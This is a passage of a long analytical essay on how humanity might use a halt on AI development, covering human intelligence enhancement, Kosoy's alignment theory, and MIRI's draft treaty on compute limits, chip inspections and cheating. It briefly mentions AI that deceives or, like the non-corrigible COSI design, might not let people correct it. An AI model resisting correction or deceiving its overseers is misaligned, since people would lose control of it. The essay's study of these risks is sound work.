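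Making many edits in one cell is a separate problem. The most sites GeneSmith and kman found edited in a single human cell were 31 with base editors and three with prime editors, in a laboratory cell line that is unusually easy to edit. They suggest giving many doses, but after the first dose the immune system may learn to attack the carrier or the editor.

Each additional edit also adds to the risk of changing the wrong DNA. The worst mistakes add or delete letters inside a gene that codes for a protein, which usually ruins the protein. Most of the variants that affect intelligence lie outside such genes, so GeneSmith and kman hope that edits that narrowly miss their targets will do little harm. They note that an average neuron has about 1,500 random mutations by age 45 and still works. This is only partly reassuring, because editing errors would cluster near the regions that matter, while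 random mutations mostly fall in unimportant places.

A cognitive neuroscientist among the commenters predicted that any substantial gain in intelligence would come with severe mental illness, because most genes have several functions. GeneSmith answered that every variant on the list already occurs in tens of thousands of people, and that variants which lower the risk of one disease tend to slightly lower the risk of others too. This is fairly good evidence about the safety of each variant, alone or in naturally occurring combinations, but much weaker evidence about the safety of making thousands of changes to a brain that developed without them.

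GeneSmith and kman proposed testing gene edits in cell cultures, then in mice, then in cows, whose milk yield would show whether editing many genes can change a trait in an adult animal. They would then treat a human brain disease before trying to raise intelligence. GeneSmith gave the project a 10 per cent chance of having something ready for human testing within five years, by the end of 2028. GeneSmith also considered direct work on alignment more important and more likely to succeed than this project.

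### Implants and emulations

A brain-computer interface uses electrodes to read signals from neurons or send signals to them. Implants already let some paralysed people type and move a cursor, but these are abilities most people already have. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that a screen already puts information into the brain quickly. To improve on reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills, and nobody knows how the brain stores those.

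tsvibt sees more promise in connecting distant parts of one brain, or even two people's brains, because neurons might learn to use the new connections without anyone having to decode them. But current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and tsvibt thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. If the number of connections doubled every five years, a hundredfold increase would take about 33 years. That rate is only an illustration, and extra connections would be useless if inserting them destroyed the tissue.

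Whole-brain emulation would run a copy of a human brain on a computer instead of improving a biological one. Scientists would have to scan a brain in enough detail to copy it, and could then test changes to the copy before keeping them. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map does not show how each neuron behaves. According to tsvibt, scientists understand a good deal about what neurons do within a second, but very little about the slower processes that thinking and learning also need.

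One reader commenting on the *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cited the prediction market Manifold, which gave a 48 per cent chance of brain emulation by 2039. Another replied that such markets are weak evidence about distant events, because people have little reason to tie up their stakes for years. Pursuing emulation during a halt would also carry risks, because a partly successful emulation could give AI developers the insight they lacked, and one with distorted emotions might not share human values. tsvibt thinks the second danger is serious because the deep brain structures that shape motives are more varied, and so harder to copy, than the outer layers.

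### Ethical and legal objections

Companies already offer to help parents pick embryos likely to be healthy or intelligent. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) warns that this creates false expectations, treats children as products and stigmatises people with the unwanted traits. Ishii wants professional bodies to warn parents, and wants policymakers to consider a ban, perhaps with later exceptions for serious diseases that begin late in life. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a September 2026 study of breast cancer scores, also recommends against using such scores on their own in routine care. The differences between embryos were usually modest, and nobody has established the long-term effects on children's health.

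The worry about treating children as products is stronger when a government wants them for a particular job. A child cannot consent to being made for alignment research, or to the risks of an untested procedure. tsvibt acknowledges the problem of consent and replies that the same methods could make the child exceptionally healthy and sane. That would benefit the child if the methods worked, but the first children would bear the risk that they didn't. Adult volunteers could at least weigh the risks for themselves.

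Others fear a hereditary elite. Scientific American's *Can CRISPR–Cas9 Boost Intelligence?* mentions the academic David Correia, who imagines the wealthy turning social power into "legacy genetics". The article answers that no advantage would stay fixed, because each generation reshuffles its genes, but a rich family could pay for enhancement again in every generation. A better reply is that the danger depends on the method. Three to six IQ points from embryo selection would matter less than the advantages rich children already have, whereas 50 points would matter enormously, and governments would have to decide who received them. Embryo selection would also be unfair to people who aren't of European descent, because researchers have trained the genetic scores used to choose embryos mostly on Europeans' descendants, and the scores usually predict less well for everyone else.

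Germline editing, which makes changes that descendants inherit, also faces legal bans. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 prohibits it in the roughly 30 countries that have ratified the treaty. Since 2015 the United States Congress has used spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. China made implanting such embryos a crime after He Jiankui's experiment. A worldwide halt on AI would need both the United States and China, and both currently block one of the main things supporters of a halt want to pursue during it.

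Governments could change these laws, and a government that accepted that the risk of extinction was serious might have good reason to. Public opinion would be an obstacle. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that approval of IVF was similarly low until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and then rose dramatically. Approval of enhancement might rise in the same way if the first children were healthy, but a harmed child could turn opinion against it for decades.

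### How the methods compare

The lead times below run from October 2026 until enhanced people could begin research. They exclude the years those people would then spend on alignment. Confidence refers to how likely it is that a method would deliver the stated gain within its lead time.

| Method | Plausible gain | Lead time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, best of 10 | 3–6 IQ points | 20–25 years | Fairly high |
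| Iterated embryo selection | 25–50 points with present scores | At least 27–35 years | Low |
| Germline editing | Up to 30 points with 2023 data, more with better data | 24–32 years on an advocate's guess | Low |
| Adult gene editing | 0–6 points with 2023 data; optimistic ceiling of 30–45 | Unknown; one critic expects 10–20 years for proof in mice alone | Very low |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Unknown | Unknown, probably decades | Very low |
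| Whole-brain emulation | Potentially very large, through speed and copying | About 13 years on a thinly supported market estimate | Very low |

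## Could unenhanced researchers find the missing theory during a pause?

If alignment research lacks the right ideas rather than smarter people, humanity may not need enhancement. One commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* made this case, arguing that people might solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. The commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever come up with an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Their lack of success is therefore weak evidence that humans can't solve it.

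The reader's main example was the ether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. They searched for it for decades because they assumed that something must be at absolute rest. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never gave up the old notions of space and time, even after Einstein published his theory in 1905. The reader concluded that a field can look stuck for years and then advance suddenly, and wanted more people to work on alignment from different starting assumptions.

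Soares and Yudkowsky would leave alignment to smarter successors, and the history of relativity partly supports them. Lorentz and Poincaré were among the best scientists of their time and still missed the crucial step. But Einstein was an unenhanced human, and a field of 20 people is unlikely to include someone like him. Physicists also knew something was wrong because their experiments repeatedly failed to detect the ether, while alignment researchers cannot yet run an equivalent experiment on a superintelligence.

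Another commenter, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, thought MIRI had once been too confident that it could solve alignment quickly and was now probably too confident that the problem was very hard. This commenter put the chance of losing most of the future's value through alignment failure at about 50 per cent and considered that more than enough to justify a pause.

### What a theory would have to supply

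Vanessa Kosoy's research programme shows what the missing theory might look like. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she aims to build a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Researchers could use it to prove that a particular AI design is aligned, provided certain assumptions hold. Cryptographers similarly prove that nobody can break a code without solving a mathematical problem they believe is very hard.

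Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to simpler programs, updates on what it observes and picks the actions with the best expected results. She lists five problems with it:

- No computer could run it.
- It does well on average across the worlds it considers, but nobody can guarantee that it will do well in the real one. It might make an irreversible mistake before it has learned enough, or the real world might not be among its hypotheses.
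- Its goals concern only its own observations, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria.
- It looks for simple descriptions of its own inputs, whereas physicists look for simple laws about particles and fields.
- It is a model of an ideal agent, so researchers can't use it to work out whether an imperfect system, such as a human, is an agent and what it wants.

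### What the theorists have proved

Much of the progress so far concerns agents whose hypotheses don't include the real world. Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel to address this problem (AXRP podcast, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of its environment, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can use incomplete descriptions and plans for the worst environment that fits them.

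Suppose one slot machine pays between $20 and $100 on average and another pays between $50 and $60, and nobody knows where in those ranges the true averages lie. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the second machine because it guarantees an average of at least $50. If the agent doesn't know the ranges, it has to learn them by playing. Its regret after T rounds is

R = T × V − expected total winnings

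where V is the best average payment it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the ranges from the start.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) describes a method that keeps regret roughly proportional to √T for a large class of such problems. Playing 100 times as many rounds multiplies total regret by only about ten, so the average loss per round falls towards zero. But Kosoy did not show that a computer could run the method in a reasonable time. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* gave a fast method for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear. It also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so they probably have no fast method. Kosoy and Pathak call the work "a small step". Kosoy had listed this question in 2023 as one part of one of 18 research directions, and a partial answer took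 three years.

Experiments with these ideas are still tiny. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares agents on gambling problems in which one option may be a trap. When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agents did at least as well as ordinary Bayesian agents. In relatively safe worlds they did substantially worse, because they kept guarding against traps that were rarely there.

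### Computational superimitation

Kosoy also has a proposal for an aligned AI, which she now calls computational superimitation, or COSI. The AI would pursue its user's goals much more effectively than the user could. It would choose its actions as follows:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, it works out which computations the universe is running, including those in human brains. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, propose a mathematical operation for this.
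2. It picks out the computations that are agents, meaning those whose behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of some goal that isn't too contrived.
3. It identifies the user among these agents. The user might be the one person in the room when the AI is switched on, who sees everything it outputs and whom it can observe. If it finds no user, or several, it discards the hypothesis.
4. It infers the user's goals from the time before it could influence them, so it has nothing to gain by manipulating the user.
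5. It chooses the plan that best serves those goals on average across all the remaining hypotheses.

This is an informal description of what the AI should optimise, and nobody has an algorithm that could do it. It assumes that a person's values are coherent enough to treat the person as a single agent. Kosoy defends this assumption as a useful approximation, like talking about the sun's centre of mass even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She leaves the case of groups of users "as an exercise to the reader", although a superintelligence would affect everyone.

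COSI also depends on an unproved conjecture that two agents of the right kind, with similar initial beliefs and mostly the same evidence, will reach similar conclusions. If the conjecture is false, the AI might believe something its user never would, such as that it is in a simulation and should please whoever runs it. Even if the conjecture is true, humans may not be the right kind of agent.

Kosoy thinks the programme will probably lead to a solution but is less sure it will do so in time. Her plan includes a stage at which people could use the design only in a "utopian scenario", for example if all work on more capable AI stopped and they had 100 years to get the aligned AI running. A long halt could therefore let people use a design that would be far too slow to compete in a race.

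### Who is doing this work?

MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. One of them, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. By August he had been out of work for over a month and had not found funding. The decision process and the search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year.

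Kosoy's own group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), consisted of her and Appel when she wrote the funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, and MIRI was one of its funders. At that rate, the $10 million that Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI would support CORAL for 25 years. Kosoy asked on the crowdfunding site Manifund for money to hire a third researcher and raised nothing, although Pathak has since published as a member of CORAL.

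Other theorists approach the problem differently. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as a game between people and AI agents and derives upper and lower limits on how much computation they need to agree. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to describe the algorithms inside a model during training, so that developers can detect deception and train against it. ARC's plan still needs a precise measure of how good an outcome is, which is roughly what COSI tries to derive from the user. In August 2025 the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, published a list of research areas in learning theory, so at least one government body takes this kind of work seriously.

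### Would ten more years help?

Soares argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme does little to speed it up. He has observed that skilled newcomers usually start a new line of research instead of advancing an existing one. If he is right, researchers mainly need more time to develop the theory. Kosoy disagrees about her own programme, which she says has many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. In a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she wrote that the bottleneck was still the number of competent researchers.

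If 20 people work on theory today, a ten-year pause with the same staff would provide 200 researcher-years, as would one year with ten times the staff. The table compares these two options under invented assumptions.

| | 20 people for ten years | 200 people for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 200 | 200 |
| Steps completed, if each takes a year and builds on the last | 10 | 1 |
| Useful researcher-years, if newcomers need two years of training | 200 | At most 20 |
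| Chance that someone has the right starting idea, if one person in 100 does | 18% | 87% |

The two are equivalent only if the work splits into independent pieces and trained people are available to do them. If each insight depends on the previous one, theory has a lead time, just as enhancement does. Five such steps of two years each would take at least ten years. In the earlier race model, superintelligence has an 86 per cent chance of arriving within ten years if nobody slows AI, and an 18 per cent chance if AI is slowed tenfold.

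A pause would also give researchers time to train others. One commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* pointed out that students routinely spend five or six years on two degrees, and suggested trying a training programme of that length before giving up on present-day humans. If the 20 researchers spent half of the first two years training 20 more, they would do 20 researcher-years of research in those two years. All 40 would then do 320 in the remaining eight, for a total of 340 instead of the 200 they would do without training anyone.

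Finding mistakes takes time too. In 2023 Kosoy conjectured that the behaviour of an ideal agent almost completely determines its goals, and later found that this was false as stated. Her theory of physicalism also could not represent an agent that thought it bad for certain computations to run, such as a simulation of someone suffering. Kosoy called this by far the biggest problem with the framework. A proposed solution appeared in full in April 2025, about two years after the agenda was published. More reviewers might have sped this up, but people need time to learn a theory before they can criticise it.

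The case for more staff in the last row of the table rests on the premise that people rarely abandon their starting assumptions. Lorentz and Poincaré, for example, kept theirs. If the premise is right, giving the same 20 people ten years adds little. If the field mainly lacks fresh ideas, as the reader believes, a pause is most useful for bringing in new people, and funders could start doing that today.

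### Could a wrong theory go unnoticed?

A theory that researchers never test on highly capable AI could be wrong without anyone knowing. Checking a proof doesn't show whether its assumptions describe real people and machines. COSI could be mathematically sound and still fail if human values don't have the structure it assumes.

Kosoy accepts that a proof would not give complete confidence. She compares it to a secure password system, which doesn't help if someone uses their birthday as the password. But she thinks it is much safer to check a clear list of assumptions than to rely on a chain of informal steps, any of which could hide a mistake. She also argues that experiments can't replace theory, because without a theory nobody can say with much confidence whether results from one AI will hold for a larger or different one.

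She has set demanding conditions for building a superintelligence based on COSI. The theory would have to be far more developed, with its assumptions reduced to a simple core and checked against physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. Researchers would also have to build small versions and examine their inner workings with tools derived from the theory. Even then, she would go ahead only if she couldn't wait for stronger evidence because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to coordinate on a pause. She supports a global moratorium that would also bind her own group.

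These tests would catch many errors, but scaled-down versions are too weak to overpower anyone, so the doubt about method remains. A good theory would reduce that doubt by predicting what should change as the AI becomes more capable, and researchers could check the early part of that prediction. The remaining risk is serious because COSI is not designed to be corrigible, which Kosoy considers an unnatural concept that is hard to formalise. If the AI inferred the wrong goals, people could not count on it to let them correct it.

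Publishing the theory would let more people check it for errors, but it could also help others build dangerous AI. Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that a real science of AI would probably make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. Kosoy gives a similar reason for not prioritizing the theory of deep learning, and says people who work on it should be prepared to withhold results. An enforced halt would make publication safer, since companies could not immediately use the results to train stronger models. Without a halt, theorists may have to hide their work from the people best placed to find its mistakes.

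## What could governments do with the time, and how long could a halt hold?

A government can stop someone from building an AI without knowing how to make it safe. Inspectors who find 100,000 undeclared chips training a new model can order the owner to switch them off, whatever goals the model would have had. Governments could therefore spend a pause, or the months before one, building the means to detect and stop dangerous projects, even if alignment researchers made no progress. These means could only keep a halt in place while people looked for a way to make superintelligence safe.

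This work could also produce results much sooner than human enhancement, which would take decades by most methods. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, cite an estimate that engineers need two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring that a competent state could not easily defeat.

People who are hopeful about alignment can support this work too. In the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that they were asking for preparation, not a change of pace now.

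### MIRI's off switch and three alternatives

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI's technical governance team, compares four courses that governments might take, and MIRI's *Summary* describes them informally. In the first, Off Switch and Halt, countries jointly build the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, which MIRI calls an "off switch", and then probably use it. An AI disaster might persuade them to agree on a short pause, which would give them time to arrange a lasting moratorium. They could also act before any disaster, since humanity might not survive the first one. Work on narrow AI for medicine and biology could continue.

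In the second scenario, a US National Project, the United States would race to build superintelligence and use it to control AI development everywhere else. MIRI expects rivals to respond with sabotage or war, and expects the winner to lose control of what it built. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by a co-author of the draft treaty, says that racing ahead of China would leave only a couple of months for safety work.

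The Light-Touch course is close to present policy. AI companies make most decisions, and governments step in mainly to stop rivals from stealing the technology. MIRI objects that this does nothing about loss of control, and that the open release of powerful models would help terrorists make weapons faster than anyone could build defences. Under a Threat of Sabotage, countries would deter each other by threatening to attack any AI project that went too far. Each country would have to spot a rival's dangerous project in time, and an attack could start a war.

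MIRI rejects these three courses mainly because none of them gives anyone enough time to solve alignment. Someone who thinks present methods will probably work would rate a national project or a light touch much higher, so the comparison depends on MIRI's pessimism about alignment. The case for building an off switch depends less on that pessimism, since even an optimist might want to be able to stop a project that was going wrong.

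### The draft agreement

The draft treaty puts the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. A technical body would coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want every country to join, and they expect most to do so once the United States and China have agreed.

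The agreement would limit the computation used to train AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic on a chip.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

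The upper limit on training computation is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

To enforce these limits, governments have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with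 as few as 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

At the declared sites, inspectors would check that the chips were only doing permitted work, mostly inference (running a finished model). Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort, because losing the income from running existing models would make restraint much more expensive for countries. More automatic controls are some way off. According to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*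 (2026), most proposals for enforcement inside the chip are still policy ideas rather than designs an engineer could build.

The agreement would also ban research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across many scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top companies, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. As a precedent, they cite a programme that began in 1994 and paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a more intrusive scheme, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work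 inside AI companies and could read their messages, code and computing records.

Under the draft, countries that broke the rules would first face sanctions and, if they persisted, sabotage or military force. But every member of the Executive Council must approve each surprise inspection, so the United States or China could block a search of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own spies, although the refusal would be a warning sign.

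The draft may also be out of date about what existing models can do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could bring superintelligence much closer just by running. Less than a year later, the employees' letter said that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, inspectors would have to check what existing models are used for, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers automatic filters that would scan every prompt and output for signs of restricted research. But inference needs relatively few chips, so the filters would have to cover almost every cluster in the world.

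### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause of about ten years that would rely less on monitoring how people use their chips. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained it in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed for training. Designers could also block the chips from running any model that had not passed a safety standard.

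One kind of inference-only chip has an approved model built permanently into its circuits. Such chips already exist, but few people want one while better models keep coming out. A pause would make them more attractive, and AI companies could keep earning money from their existing models.

Producing enough of these chips would take time, and meanwhile governments would have to find and monitor the old ones. Fithian expects most owners to be easy to trace, because a business that spends $10 million on computers reports it to the tax authorities to claim the deduction. New chips are easier to control because only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss.

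Fithian also thinks that cheating on a halt by advancing the frontier in secret would require an enormous operation. Training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and he says China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can check on the other. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen also acknowledge that the pause might fail if governments did not find enough of the existing chips, and that companies that own approved models could become privileged monopolists. They say the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

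### How fast would a compute limit erode?

A limit on computation weakens as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Suppose that dangerous AI needs G times the permitted computation today, and that the amount needed falls by a factor of k every year. The limit then stops working after

t = ln G / ln k years.

Nobody knows G, but Fithian's figures for Astra give a rough sense of its scale. If Astra's 100,000 chips each matched an H100 running at half its peak speed for five months, they performed about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 650 times the draft's upper limit, and the real figure is probably higher if the chips were faster than H100s. If G is 1,000, dangerous AI needs only slightly more computation than this estimate. The table shows how long the draft's limit and one ten times stricter would hold.

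| Yearly fall in computation needed | Limit fails after (G = 1,000) | Ten times stricter limit fails after |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 6x | 3.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 16x | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 60x | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

Scher and colleagues take the 3x rate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who gave a rate of 6x in December 2025. MIRI's technical governance team published estimates of 16x and 60x the same month. All these rates come from years when researchers could work without restriction and run large experiments. A halt would probably lower the rate, but nobody has measured by how much.

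Making the limit ten times stricter extends a halt by only about two years if algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, and by about seven months if it grows 60x. It also forces inspectors to look for smaller groups of chips. After two and a half years of 3x growth, a single H100 could do what 16 can do today. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, below which training runs are too small to police. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued, and they think monitoring them would be wrong even if governments could do it.

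MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as chips. For a 1,000-fold gap to last 20 years, the computation needed would have to fall by less than a factor of 1.41 a year. For the gap to last 30 years, long enough for some forms of human enhancement, the factor would have to be below 1.26. In most recent years it has been at least 3, so the research ban would have to stop most progress, including any made in secret.

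Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress at 3x per year. Another such discovery could make the limit ineffective with little warning, and a different approach to AI might not need many chips.

Reducing the number of chips would partly offset better algorithms. If algorithms improved 3x a year but half of all chips capable of training disappeared each year, including any that cheaters had hidden, the most capable model a cheater could train would improve as if the rate were 1.5x. A 1,000-fold gap would then last 17 years instead of 6.3. If algorithms improved 6x a year, it would last 6.3 years. The hardwired pause has an advantage here because it stops production of these chips. But hidden chips might last longer than this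 example assumes.

If the number of chips grows, the gap closes sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power can keep growing during a pause that everyone obeys, so a secret project could make the same advance in less time. The countries would then need closer monitoring to catch it, and that monitoring might eventually cost more than they were willing to pay. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council limit yearly chip production to reduce this danger.

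### Would countries cheat?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that national leaders who understood superintelligence would have no reason to build it in secret, because they would die too. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they accept that a government might take the risk if it saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but they think those odds are badly wrong. However, Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 per cent, so a government could accept those experts' estimate and still be tempted to build it.

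An agreement would have to deter such governments as well as persuade them. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept limited military action, or even war, against a country determined to continue. They want members to make this clear in advance so that nobody miscalculates. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as precedent. They also point out that humanity has avoided a large nuclear war for more than 80 years since inventing the atomic bomb, and suggest that another 80 years before superintelligence "might well be enough".

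The nuclear non-proliferation regime did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting the bomb. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and they think one superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. An AI halt would therefore need a better record than nuclear non-proliferation. Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up. If a halt had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 67 per cent chance of lasting 20 years but only a 20 per cent chance of lasting 80.

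Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that countries would have to weigh a short-term gain from cheating against the future benefits of cooperation. The threat of losing those benefits works well in trade disputes, where each side can punish the other later. It works less well if a government believes that superintelligence would give it permanent dominance, because other countries might then be unable to punish it. Early detection would matter more than the threat in that case.

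*AI breakout time* proposes basing an agreement on how long a country would need to build dangerous AI after deciding to break the rules. Governments would keep this breakout time long enough for others to notice and respond. The paper cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent and blames its collapse mostly on political pressures that had little to do with this design. That is a fair defence of the method, but an AI halt would have to survive such pressures for much longer. Breakout time is also shorter if countries keep their chips. Scher and colleagues say a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if countries scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, but they think this would sacrifice too much useful AI.

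Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, doubt that there will be a treaty. Jeremie Harris told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a deadly AI accident to push the American and Chinese leaders into direct talks, but warns that the United States cannot yet verify a halt in China. If he is right, governments should develop verification now so that it is ready when leaders want it.

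### Surveillance and concentrated power

Critics object that AI chips have many legitimate uses, and that governments have no proven way to identify dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else. Some have called chip regulation a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects this description. It discusses Plan A, a separate proposal for a later pause, under which the United States and China would know where all the chips are so that neither could break the deal. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep up to 16 H100s without inspection, far more computing power than most households own.

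This is a good reply as long as dangerous AI needs thousands of chips, but it weakens as training grows more efficient, because inspectors then have to look at smaller owners. The restrictions on research are more intrusive from the start. Scientists could face interviews by foreign officials and lose the right to publish, even if they had never broken a rule. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but think the danger justifies this one. They hope to limit the harm by defining the banned topics narrowly.

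A halt would also give a few governments great power. The United States and China could each veto changes to rules the rest of the world had to follow, and either might use the monitoring system against its own critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give countries time to set up better institutions first.

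This reply assumes that somebody succeeds in aligning superintelligence, which MIRI does not expect on the present course, so it is more persuasive to people who are optimistic about alignment but worried about tyranny. A pessimist would weigh some added risk of authoritarian rule against a large risk of extinction. Either way, the danger depends on when the halt begins. MIRI thinks the risk of permanent authoritarian rule would be relatively low if many countries built the off switch together, and more severe if one country had already used AI to gain an overwhelming advantage.

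### Who decides when to end it?

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would have a years-long record of solving related problems, and experts would agree that the researchers' methods work for superintelligence. Governments would have strong controls against misuse. A single, globally monitored project would then develop AI cautiously. Governments might also want answers to unemployment and concentrated power. Since the United States and China could each veto a change to the compute limits, both would have to find the evidence good enough.

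These conditions would satisfy many people who doubt only that there is enough time, but all of them could be met while the danger remained. A record of solved problems would come from systems too weak to overpower anyone, so it would do less to reassure someone who doubts present research methods. Someone who thinks today's experts cannot recognise a correct solution would not trust their consensus either.

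Soares proposes that researchers turn from AGI to human enhancement, which regulators could evaluate more easily. They could check whether an enhanced volunteer was healthy, solved harder problems and made better predictions than before. A failed trial would harm a few people, and others could learn from it. But before ending the halt, governments would still have to decide whether to trust the enhanced researchers' design for superintelligence.

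Some people would exempt one internationally supervised laboratory from the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from If Anyone Builds It. They say that a group of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can. They also worry that the laboratory's leaders would come to see approving research as their job. Scientists would keep promising cures for cancer and enormous wealth, and someone would have to refuse them year after year, probably for decades.

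Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from two disasters in 1986, at the Chernobyl nuclear reactor and on the space shuttle Challenger, that three delays "seems to be the human limit", though they don't mean this entirely seriously. Operators at Chernobyl had tried and failed to complete the same safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985. They went ahead with a fourth attempt even though conditions had become dangerous, and they expected to lose their jobs if they failed again. NASA launched Challenger after several delays, partly because its managers thought their job was to launch shuttles.

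Two disasters are not enough to establish such a limit. NASA had postponed the previous shuttle mission, Columbia's, more than three times that winter before it flew safely. But the disasters do show how embarrassment and a tight schedule can lead competent people to ignore a warning. Officials deciding whether to end a halt would face the same pressures, particularly after 20 years of promises that safe superintelligence was nearly ready. MIRI needs those officials to resist these pressures, even though its leaders have little confidence in similar officials running a laboratory.

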